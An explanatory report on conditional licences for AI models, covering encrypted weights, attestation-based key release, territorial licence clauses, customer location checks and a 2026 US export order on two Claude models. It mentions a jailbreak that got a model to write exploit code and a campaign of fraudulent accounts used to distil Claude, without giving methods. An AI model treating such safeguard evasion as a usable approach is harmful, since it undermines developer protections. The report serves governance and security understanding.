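# Restricting where, when and on what hardware an AI model may run

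## What a conditional licence for an AI model is

A conditional licence for an AI model permits use of the model only while certain conditions hold. The conditions can concern where the model runs, the date or time of day, and how well the hardware resists attack.

Suppose a hospital group wants an AI model to summarise patient records. Its rules require those records to stay on its own servers, so it cannot send them to an outside company. The developer does not want to hand over a copy that the hospital group, or a thief inside it, could pass on. They agree on a licence that lets the hospital group run the model on its own servers, inside one country, until 31 December, on hardware of a stated security level (a grade for how strong an attacker a chip or a facility can resist).

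The example is fictional, but such customers exist. When Google's Gemini models became available to run in customers' own data centres, the chipmaker NVIDIA pointed to public-sector, healthcare and financial organisations whose rules on security and where data may be stored had previously kept them from using the technology.

### Weights, keys, signatures and firmware

Most of what the developer delivers is a very large file of model weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that shape how it responds. To run the model, a machine loads the weights into memory and combines them arithmetically with the user's input to produce an answer. The file does not wear out and can be copied like any other. Anyone with the unencrypted weights and suitable hardware can run the model without further contact with the developer.

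A developer can avoid the problem by never releasing the weights. A hosted model runs on its provider's machines, and users reach it over a network. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run them. According to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for businesses, a company that runs such a model itself keeps its prompts and data in-house. It must also secure the system, monitor its use and fix its vulnerabilities, often without the indemnities that a hosting provider would offer. The hospital wants something in between, where it keeps the weights in its own building without having control of them.

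Encryption makes that arrangement conceivable. It scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a short secret number, can restore it. In *Tessera* (2026), a design for protecting weights on devices outside the data centre, the developer generates a random 256-bit key for each model. The developer then has to guard only the key instead of an enormous file. It can ship the encrypted weights to the hospital in October, on a disk if necessary, and decide in November whether to send the key.

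A digital signature shows who approved a file but does not hide its contents. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file, and changing a single character makes the check fail. Key pairs can also be used to send a secret to a particular machine. *Tessera* gives each device its own pair, with the private key fused into the chip. The developer encrypts the model's key with the device's public key, so only that chip can recover it.

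Ordinary encryption doesn't protect the weights while they are in use, because a machine must decrypt them to compute with them, and its owner could copy them then. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's operator. Remote attestation is a signed statement by hardware about what it is and what software it runs, which someone can check from a distance. Confidential computing is work done inside an attested environment of this kind, a definition that Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* takes from an industry consortium.

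All of this depends on firmware, the low-level software built into a device. A device normally accepts firmware only with its maker's signature, because whoever writes the firmware can determine what the device reports about itself. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes a modest system that needs four keys. The company distributing the model makes a signing key for its application and puts the public half into the operating system of the protected environment. It signs that operating system with the device's secure-boot key, which guards the start-up process. It burns a third key into fuses that only the protected environment can read, and encrypts the model with a fourth. Anyone who obtains the model key can read the weights. The signing key would instead let them get the device to accept software that the distributor never approved.

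### Contract, permit and signed file

People use the word "licence" for three quite different things, and the hospital may need all of them.

The most familiar kind is a contract with the user. Open-weight models often come with bespoke terms, and Cooley lists limits on commercial use, volume, branding and using the model to build a competitor. The Turing Way's *Legal Status of AI/ML model weights*, a chapter of an open handbook for researchers, describes Responsible AI Licences, which ban listed uses and require anyone who shares the model to impose the same bans. One such licence forbids using the model for medical advice or to interpret medical results, so the hospital would have to read it closely. These terms mostly restrict purposes, but a developer could also write limits on country, date and type of server into the same document.

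The Turing Way explains that it is unsettled whether US copyright covers model weights, since an automated process produces them. This matters most once a copy has leaked, because a contract binds the hospital, which signed it, but not a stranger who finds the weights online. Without copyright, the developer has fewer grounds to sue that stranger.

A government's export permit is separate: it is the state's permission to send a controlled item abroad or make it available to a foreign person at home. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not verify each user's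 nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

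The order was worded narrowly but acted as a total restriction, because nobody could measure the condition it depended on. If the hospital had been American and had used Fable 5, letting a foreign radiologist on its staff use the model would have counted as an export.

In its newest sense, a licence is a signed file that a machine checks. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released an early version of an open format for such files, called the Weight Custody Manifest. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by an OPAQUE executive, describes what the manifest contains. It identifies a particular set of weights, lists the software configurations that may run them, and states what evidence the hardware must supply. The model's builder and the custodian, which runs the service holding the key, both sign it. In a small trial by the author, the service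 released the key to an approved configuration but refused a modified one, reporting that its measurement was not on the accepted list.

That trial used made-up evidence and a placeholder key. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, notes that the 91 checks in the public test suite likewise test the protocol's logic but not the hardware. OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers.

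The contract, the permit and the file can have different terms. If the hospital and the developer extend their contract to March but nobody signs a new file, the model stops during the night shift on 31 December. If the contract has an end date but the file doesn't, the hospital can keep running the model after its right to use it has ended.

### What the condition attaches to, and what its parts are

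The hospital's licence restricts only the model, so the same servers may run anything else at any time without the developer's permission. A restriction on a chip applies whatever model runs on it. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued a rule of this type. BIS (2026) presents it as closing off remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires data centres to have a licence to use such chips to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement depends on the chip and the customer, so switching models would not avoid it.

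Checking a condition is also different from enforcing it. To let the developer check, the hospital could send it a monthly attestation showing where its servers are and what they run, and the developer could sue if a report looked wrong. Enforcement would mean that the model stops when the report looks wrong. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) compare the two in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a proposal for building such functions into AI chips. Enforcement prevents violations, whereas checking relies on finding violators and punishing them. Enforcement can also keep more of the user's activity private, because the device doesn't have to report the details to anyone. But it is harder to build, and it gives whoever sets the rules a very easy way to control what other people do with their machines.

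Whichever the parties choose, a usable condition has to specify who is bound, what is measured and by whom, what happens if the condition is not met, and who can change it. For the hospital, the answers might look like this.

| | Inside one country | Until 31 December | Stated security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The hospital group and any contractor running its servers | The same | The same, and in effect whoever buys the servers |
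| What someone measures | How far the servers are from a trusted server at a known location | The time on a clock the hospital cannot set | The chip's signed statement of its type and firmware |
| Who measures | A firm both sides accept | The service that holds the key | The service that holds the key |
| What happens on failure | No new key until the check succeeds | The running copy stops | That machine gets no key; others carry on |
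| Who can change the rule | Both sides, and the government if a permit names the country | The developer, by signing a new date | The developer, when someone finds a flaw in the chip |

All the measurements are indirect. For example, a check that a model is running inside a country measures a distance and infers the location from it. A condition can fail because the inference was wrong, even if the equipment worked.

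Whoever takes the measurements should not have a reason to cheat. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, written for deployments much like the hospital's, therefore splits the roles. The model provider writes the policy for releasing the key, and a separate authority applies it. The company operating the servers gets neither the key nor the decrypted weights, though the design still relies on it to keep the machines running. The Weight Custody Manifest adds another precaution. The key service uses a manifest it already has on record, so the hospital cannot sign a more generous licence for itself and present that instead.

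NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires a system to fail closed, meaning it stops working when it cannot confirm a condition. This suits the developer, but a hospital has reason to be less keen. The key service can be unable to distinguish a broken network link from an attempted theft, and the ward loses its software in both cases. The parties might agree on a grace period in which the software keeps running, but a dishonest user could also keep using it during that time.

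In a contract negotiation, it is easy to overlook who can change the rule later. Petrie and colleagues consider several possible holders of this power, from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. They also suggest that a device could stop working unless it installs updated firmware about every three months. A hospital that accepted such a clause would be agreeing to rules that had not been written yet.

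### Four strengths of enforcement

The weakest way to enforce a conditional licence is by contract alone. The developer hands over the weights unencrypted, and the hospital promises to keep to the agreed country, date and hardware. This assumes the user is honest, or at least fears a lawsuit, and it places no limit on physical access. A large hospital with a legal department and a reputation to protect may well keep its promise, but everyone else who can reach the file would have to keep it too, including a disgruntled administrator or someone who breaks into the network. Pogorelec notes that once the weights leave the developer's data centre, the developer has no technical means of enforcing the contract.

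A check by the hosting provider is much harder to evade. The weights stay on the provider's machines, and each request passes through software that can inspect the account, the apparent location and the date before answering. A dishonest user has no physical access to the weights but can still lie about the facts, since the provider sees only what arrives over the network. Lying hardly matters for an expiry date, because the provider uses its own clock, but it matters more for a user's country. The hospital cannot use this method because its records would have to leave the building.

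In the method that fits the hospital's case, the hospital holds the encrypted weights, and a service releases the key only to a machine whose attestation meets the licence's conditions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which reviews hardware mechanisms for governing AI, concludes that current hardware can protect weights in roughly this way. The design is meant to work even if the user is dishonest and has full administrative control of the servers, but it assumes that nobody mounts a skilled physical attack on the chips. NVIDIA's threat model explicitly excludes physical attack, side channels (leaks through such things as timing or power use) and a corrupt administrator at the key service. Excluding physical attack leaves a large gap when the licensee keeps the machines on its own premises.

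It also assumes that the approved software is secure. Attestation shows that a machine runs the approved program, but if that program can export the weights, attestation doesn't prevent it from doing so. Renewal limits some of the damage. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, a running copy must renew its authorisation at set intervals, and if the authorisation lapses, the copy must stop and wipe its key. Renewal does nothing against a thief who already has the decrypted weights. According to *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), revocation can cut off future keys and updates but cannot recall weights that someone has extracted.

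A chip could be designed to require an operating licence, a signed digital permission without which it will not do some or all work. This would restrict even a user who held the weights unencrypted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a version in which chips lose functions if an expected confirmation does not arrive in time. The scheme relies on expiry because the chip's owner controls what reaches it and could block an order to stop. Petrie and colleagues therefore regard refusing to renew a time-limited licence as the only reliable remote off-switch.

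This approach does not rely on the user's honesty. It assumes that the user has physical access to the chip and unlimited time to attack it, so it works only if the chip resists tampering. Petrie and colleagues propose a sealed enclosure that erases the chip's secrets when someone tries to open it, intended to withstand even attacks by a state. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that full governance of this kind is not yet available for most hardware. It would also restrict only the chips that have the mechanism. A hospital employee who extracted the weights could run them on any capable machine without it, and the operating licence would have no effect there.

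## What counts as the place of use

The hospital group's licence lets it run the model inside one country. Suppose one of its radiologists goes on holiday to Portugal and logs in from a hotel to read an urgent scan, while the model still runs on servers in the licensed country. Whether this breaks the licence depends on whether the licence restricts where the servers are or where the user is, and whoever drafted it may not have noticed the difference.

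### Five meanings of place

The place of use can be any of these:

- the server location, where the machine running the model stands
- the user location, where the person sending the request is at that moment
- the user's nationality, which some rules combine with permanent residence
- the company's home, where the user's employer is registered, has its headquarters or has its owners
- the place of effect, where someone uses the output

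For a local nurse asking about a local patient, all five are the same country. They differ in the following fictional cases. An Indian citizen on a temporary visa writes software in Texas for a Texan company, using a model hosted in Virginia. A Canadian consultant on a week's trip to Shanghai uses the same model to finish a report for a client in Toronto. A company registered in Singapore rents servers in Malaysia and runs a model on them for its parent company in China.

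| | Engineer in Texas | Consultant in Shanghai | Singapore company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server location | United States | United States | Malaysia |
| User location | United States | China | Singapore |
| Nationality | India | Canada | Several |
| Company's home | United States | Canada | Registered in Singapore, owned in China |
| Place of effect | United States | Canada | China |

A ban on use "in China" applies to the consultant if the phrase refers to the user's location, and to the Singapore company if it refers to ownership or effect. It applies to neither if the phrase refers to the server's location. A rule that only Americans may use the model excludes the engineer, who passes every other test for use in the United States.

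Which meaning to choose depends on what the developer is worried about. If a foreign government might seize a machine with the weights on it, the developer should restrict the server location. If the worry is that a rival country's companies will benefit from the model, ownership matters much more, because those companies can rent servers almost anywhere. If the worry is local law, the choice is harder, because different laws use different tests for where they apply. The European Union's AI Act relies partly on the place of effect, covering providers and business users outside the Union when someone uses their system's output inside it.

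### Territorial clauses in open-weight licences

Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, people domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there receive no rights to Llama 4's open-weight multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The exclusion does not apply to people who only use a product built on such a model. When Meta announced that it would keep an earlier multimodal model out of the EU, it blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*.

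Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* covers several borderline cases. An EU resident who works directly for a company based elsewhere may use the models for that job but not for private purposes. A company based outside the EU may let developers in its EU office use the models, and may sell the resulting product to EU customers. The company may be a subsidiary of an EU company, as long as its EU affiliates take no part in development or distribution.

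Meta goes by a company's own principal place of business, or a private person's domicile, regardless of where the servers are or who owns the company. A Paris company that rented servers in Texas would still have no licence, but a Texas company could have its Paris office do the work.

A download page cannot easily apply this rule, because a website can estimate where a visitor's connection comes from but not where the visitor's employer has its principal place of business. *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, by Durner, records a notice on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that Meta had disallowed access in the EU when Llama 3.2 came out. If the barrier went by connection, it would have stopped the Texas company's developers in Paris, who had permission, and let through a Parisian without permission who was on a business trip to New York.

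Users also have to work out which models the clause covers. Hugging Face user ptrdvn asked about Llama 3.3 70B in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, and Meta's account replied that this model is text only.

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, restricts the use of some of its models by territory. The licence for Hunyuan Image 3.0, an image generator, opens with a notice in capitals that the agreement does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea (Tencent, 2025). The licence for Hunyuan 3D 2.1, which generates three-dimensional models, defines the licensed "Territory" as the whole world except the same places.

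The difference matters to travellers. An American who took a laptop with Llama 4 on it to Rome for a holiday would keep the licence, because the trip wouldn't change their domicile. If the model were Hunyuan Image 3.0, the licence would, on its wording, stop applying once the laptop entered Italy. Licences in the Hunyuan 3D series also forbid using or displaying the output outside the Territory, so the place of effect counts too. A designer could generate a figurine in Tokyo within the licence's terms and then breach them by exhibiting it in Seoul.

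Both companies have since released models without such clauses. VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* reports that the April 2026 preview of Tencent's language model Hy3 had geographical restrictions, which hindered adoption, and that the full release dropped them. Tencent now distributes Hy3 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no territorial limits, and one of its distribution partners is South Korean. In August 2026, Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* announced a multimodal Meta model under the same licence. The older models' terms have not changed, so an EU company may use Muse Glimmer freely but still has no licence for the multimodal Llama 4.

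### Who could sue

If an EU company ignored the Llama clause, Meta would be the obvious claimant. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) or Switzerland contract with Meta's Irish subsidiary, and everyone else contracts with the American parent. A competitor that had followed the rules could not sue for breach, because it would have no contract with the company that ignored them.

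It is less clear what Meta could sue for. A licensee that promises not to use a model in France and then uses it there has breached a contract. The Llama clause, however, doesn't grant EU companies the rights at all. If one of them used the model anyway, the natural claim would be copyright infringement, as it would be against someone who printed a novel without permission. That claim succeeds only if copyright protects the weights.

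US law has not settled whether copyright protects model weights, because an automated process produces them. US copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture made by a machine. Effort and expense are not enough either. In *Feist v. Rural*, a 1991 case about telephone directories, the Supreme Court required at least a little creativity. A developer can reply that its staff made many creative choices, such as which data to include and how to design the network, but none of them chose the individual numbers in the file or could have predicted them. A claim against a Paris company would probably be decided under French and EU law, which requires the author's own intellectual creation and so raises a similar doubt.

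Meta could fall back on a contract claim, since its agreement treats use of the model as acceptance of the terms. The company might answer that it isn't bound by an agreement that gave it no rights to the model. Meta would also struggle to show a financial loss, because it gave the model away to everyone else. A court order to stop the use would be more useful to Meta than damages, but Meta would first have to discover the use, and a downloaded model sends Meta no usage data.

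### Country and ownership rules for hosted models

A hosting provider has the simpler remedy of closing the account. Anthropic offers its Claude models only in countries on a published list, which excludes China and Russia. In September 2025 it extended the rule to cover ownership, barring any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the company itself operated. Anthropic said it did this because companies from those regions had been getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Meta's Llama terms, by contrast, allow use by such subsidiaries.

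"Indirectly" needs a definition. Suppose a company in Shanghai owns 60% of a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which owns 80% of the company in Singapore. Multiplying the stakes gives 48%, just under half. But a rule that follows control down the chain would bar the Singapore company, because each owner holds a majority of the next company. Anthropic presented its rule as being about control, which favours the stricter reading.

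The provider then has to find out who its customers are and where. It can combine several checks.

| Check | What it indicates | Whom it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Roughly where the connection comes from | Travellers, and anyone whose traffic passes through another country |
| Payment card | The country of the bank that issued it | Migrants who kept their old bank, and people using someone else's account |
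| Telephone number | The country whose network issued it | People who moved and kept their number, and users of rented numbers |
| Identity document | Nationality on the day of the check | Dual nationals, and people who take over an account afterwards |
| Company records | Where a company is registered and, if the register is good, who owns it | Companies with concealed owners or new ones |

Network addresses are the easiest to check, because commercial databases match blocks of addresses to countries and software can look up each request automatically. A virtual private network (VPN) defeats this check by relaying the user's traffic through a server in another country, so the provider sees that server's address. VPNs also have many innocent users, including companies that route all their staff's traffic through one office for security, so a provider that blocked every known VPN would lose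 some of its best customers.

Identity documents are harder to fake but slower and more intrusive to collect. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking some business customers for a government document from a supported country before giving them access to certain advanced models. Each document could be used to verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder to open many accounts.

Even a perfect check on the customer would not cover the customer's own users. Greenberg Traurig warns that people also reach models indirectly, through internal tools, automated agents and sales software with a model built in. In the hospital's case, the provider might see one account sending thousands of requests a day. It could not tell which came from a nurse on the ward and which from a contractor abroad.

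### How well users evade the rules

The best measurement of casual evasion comes from scientific writing. In *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024), Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy looked for ChatGPT's influence on research papers from countries where OpenAI did not offer the service, including China and Russia. They trained a classifier to recognise word choices typical of early ChatGPT, such as "delve", and applied it to papers on three large preprint sites. They estimated that by August 2023 researchers had used ChatGPT in about 12.6% of the papers. The rate was 7.7% higher in the countries without official access.

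Many researchers in these countries write English as a second language and want help with it, so the study compared Asian countries with and without access. It again found more use where access was barred. The gap also appeared before China's first major domestic chatbot became widely available. The classifier detects vocabulary and can't show where a model was used, so co-authors abroad may account for some of the papers. Still, the classifier should have found very little use if the country rule had worked.

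Evasion can also be organised. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to copy its abilities from its outputs. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Resellers supplied much of the access. One network of them ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed this traffic with requests from ordinary customers. Closing an account achieved little because another replaced it. These figures include only the accounts that Anthropic found.

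An individual can get around a country rule for perhaps a few dollars a month, at the risk of having the account closed. A company pays much more, because it needs accounts, payment methods and staff to manage them. Identity and ownership checks raise the cost further. These checks probably deter multinationals that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but such companies would have obeyed a written rule anyway.

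### Renting chips abroad

The company in Singapore with a Chinese parent has real counterparts. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives in their suitcases. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced NVIDIA chips in a Malaysian data centre, and the engineers planned to train a model there and take it back to China.

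The chips never entered China, so restrictions on shipping them there did not prevent the company, a foreign customer, from using them. Knowing where the chips were would not have helped either, because they were where the data centre was supposed to keep them.

The rules described so far would affect the Singapore company very differently. Meta's EU exclusion would not apply to it, and Malaysia is within Tencent's Territory. Anthropic's ownership rule would bar it from using Claude. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips would place no requirement on the company, but the Malaysian data centre would need a licence before providing it with significant computing, because the company's ultimate parent is in China. The data centre would therefore have to identify that parent, possibly from the documents of a company formed only a month earlier.

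### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

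Anthropic received the licence requirement described in the previous section at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The requirement covered "any destination worldwide" as well as foreign persons, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, though he cited laws meant to keep technology from foreign military intelligence. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

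The order combined several meanings of place. According to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, it covered taking the model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person on American soil. Lawyers call the last of these a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, even if nothing leaves the building.

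Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the definition of "foreign person" excludes citizens and lawful residents, most clearly permanent residents, and includes organisations not incorporated in the United States. The Indian engineer in Texas, who is on a temporary visa, would have to stop using Fable 5, while an Indian colleague at the next desk with a green card could continue. Anthropic could not tell them apart by passport, network address or employer.

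Anthropic turned off both models for everyone because it could not tell foreign persons from other users. Even a very accurate check would not have been enough. Suppose a model has 100 million users, 60 million of them foreign persons, and the provider's check stops 99.9% of the foreign persons. The provider would still serve 60,000 people illegally, which carries criminal penalties. It could avoid all violations only by turning the model off for everyone, so a severe penalty turns a condition that nobody can verify into a general ban.

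The 90-minute deadline was part of the problem too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that blocking only foreign persons was not technically feasible at such short notice. Given a month, Anthropic might have demanded documents from every user, or served only American organisations willing to vouch for their staff. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) observes that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but it is hard to see what else a cautious company would have done in the time it had.

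The two sides disagreed about whether the danger justified the restrictions. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter against the restrictions. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem had damaged the government's trust. Another report said that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, which would have explained why the government was concerned about foreigners. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that this report relied on a single source, and that Anthropic said the government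 had never raised the matter.

### Whether access is an export

The order also depended on a doubtful reading of the law. Someone in Toronto could send Fable 5 a question and receive an answer while the model's weights stayed in the United States. If that is not an export, the place of use is where the server is, and the government had no power under these rules to stop it.

Past practice favours this view. Mayer Brown points to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security did not treat remote use of software as an export, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it.

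The government's best reply involves distillation, training a new model on an existing model's answers. If enough questions can extract a model's abilities, answering them might amount to releasing the model. Harvard Law Review draws a close parallel with ordinary software. With a lot of work, engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version that machines run, but the deemed-export rule excludes the machine version. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing the machine version a release of the source code, it is difficult to see why distillation should make every chat a release of the model.

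The essay credits the law professor Alan Rozenshtein with a more promising argument, that some answers could themselves be controlled technology if they contained information necessary to build a controlled item. Each answer reaches the user, so it is clearly released. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models and identified no such answers or items.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The arguments against the government look stronger, but they did not affect access on 12 June, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and a court needs much longer to rule.

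### How the government lifted the order

Lutnick first relaxed the restrictions on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter in which he allowed access to Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He could change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

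This replaced a condition that Anthropic could not check with one that it could, because the company knew which organisations held its accounts and could compare them with a list. Whether a listed organisation had foreign staff no longer mattered. But only selected customers got access, and everyone else had to wait, including Americans whom the original order was never meant to stop.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the commitments that Lutnick gave as his reason. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of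 the time, though the filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

The public commitments don't mention users' location or nationality. The dispute began over a rule about foreigners, but it ended with promises about safeguards, which applied to Americans too. In response to the 18 days without access, some European politicians described Washington's power as a "kill switch". Customers' contracts gave them little protection. Spencer Fane notes that the interruption was too long for the usual compensation for outages and too short for the usual right to terminate.

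Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. According to Spencer Fane, the letter sets no criteria for reimposing it and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. If Commerce issued the same order again, Anthropic would once more have to work out which of its users were foreign persons, perhaps within 90 minutes as before.

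## Unlocking a model only on approved machines

The hospital group will run the model on its own servers, so the model's developer has no account to close if the group breaks the rules. The developer can still control the key to the encrypted weights by having a key service release it only to machines that pass attestation.

### How the key reaches the machine

The developer first encrypts the weights. It also packs the software that will load and run them into a single file, called an image, and computes the image's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the developer signs the image, then gives the key service the decryption key and a policy for when to release it.

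The hospital's technicians switch the server's GPU, the chip that does most of the arithmetic, into a confidential mode. They start the image as a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the technicians cannot read it. As the software loads, the hardware records hashes of it, called measurements.

The software now asks for the key. The key service's verifier replies with a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The processor and the GPU sign reports about themselves that are tied to this number. Without the nonce, the hospital could save a good report in November, install different software in January and send the old report again.

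To check the reports, the verifier traces each signature to a certificate from the chip's manufacturer and compares the measurements with reference values the developer approved in advance. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) point out in *KNOX* that several verifiers can check the same report without trusting one another, so the hospital's regulator could repeat the check itself.

The verifier needs evidence from both the processor and the GPU because the weights pass through both. Intel considers it safer to check them together because the processor's protected environment establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data flowing between the two chips. Intel's verification service can forward the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA for checking, in which case a developer that chose Intel as its verifier would also depend on NVIDIA.

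The model's key still has to cross a network that the hospital's technicians control. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes protecting it with a temporary key pair. The protected software keeps the private half in its encrypted memory and puts the public half in the signed report. The key service uses that public half to encrypt the model's key. The technicians can copy the encrypted key in transit, but only the environment that produced the report can decrypt it.

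The software then decrypts the weights inside the protected environment. Existing methods for computing on numbers while they stay encrypted would avoid this step, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for AI models at the scale and speed users need.

### The hospital's licence as a policy

Written for a key service, the licence might look like this:

```
Model:           records-summary-2, and no other
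Software:        image with hash 4ab9..., remote login off
Security level:  confidential mode on, debugging off,
                 processor firmware 12 or later, GPU firmware 8 or later
Region:          licensed country, confirmed within the past 24 hours
Expiry:          31 December 2026, 23:59
Lease:           24 hours, then ask again
Otherwise:       send no key
```

At 7:00 on Monday 9 November, a server in the hospital's basement starts the approved image and requests the key. The key service finds its new nonce in the reports, along with the hash 4ab9 and firmware versions 12 and 9. Both chips are in confidential mode with debugging off. The service looks up a location check from 5:30 that morning to confirm the region, and reads its own clock to check the expiry date. Every condition is met, so it sends the key, which the server may use until 7:00 on Tuesday.

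On Thursday the summaries are slow to appear, so an administrator adds a diagnostic tool to the image and restarts the server. It is the same machine in the same basement, and the licence has seven weeks left, but adding the tool has changed the image's hash, which now begins with 91d0. The key service rejects the request and records a failed software check.

The key service cannot distinguish the administrator's harmless change from a malicious one. The hospital can restore the old image or ask the developer to approve the new one. A security patch would also change the hash, so the hospital's contract should specify how quickly the developer will approve updates. Otherwise, the hospital might have to delay a patch or go without the model until the developer approves the new image.

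The key service should log both requests. NVIDIA requires a log of attestations and key releases that leaves out prompts, responses, weights, keys and customer data, so the developer could read this log without seeing anything about a patient.

### Which conditions the hardware can prove

Attestation supports only part of this policy.

| Line of the policy | What supports it | What could still go wrong |
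|---|---|---|
| Model | The key, which opens only these weights | The developer encrypted the wrong version |
| Software | The measured hash | The approved software has a flaw |
| Security level | The chips' signed reports of their type, firmware and settings | Someone finds a flaw in firmware that the policy accepts |
| Region | A separate location check | The server moves after the check |
| Expiry | The key service's clock | A copy that already has the key keeps running |
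| Lease | The approved software, which must delete the key on time | The software has a flaw, or misjudges the time |

The software line in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* specifies a minimal version of the Ubuntu operating system, a minimum driver version and an image with remote login disabled. Someone must register the image's hash with the verifier before the service releases any production key.

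An attestation can also include a claim about where a machine is. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, has defined a common attestation format called the Entity Attestation Token. *RFC 9711* (Lundblade, 2025) lists location among the claims that a token can contain, along with hardware model, software version and debug status. A pre-publication query from the RFC Editor quotes the location fields, which include latitude, longitude, altitude, accuracy, heading and speed.

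A token's signature proves which device reported a location, but not that the device was there. *RFC 9711*, the IETF's standard for these tokens, provides a field for coordinates, but the device has to get them from a source such as a satellite receiver, which few servers have. Even an honestly reported position can be out of date, because a token can include the position from the last time the device received a satellite signal, possibly days earlier, with a separate timestamp showing its age. Groups that adopt the standard can also prohibit the location claim, for example to protect phone users' privacy. The developer therefore needs a separate check of where the server is, such as timing its replies to a computer at a known location.

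The policy's last line matters because, under the same standard, a token can report four outcomes for comparing a measurement with its reference value: success, failure, comparison not run, and measurement absent. A comparison might not run because the machine ran out of memory, for example. If the key service refused only after a failure, it would send the key to a machine that nobody had checked.

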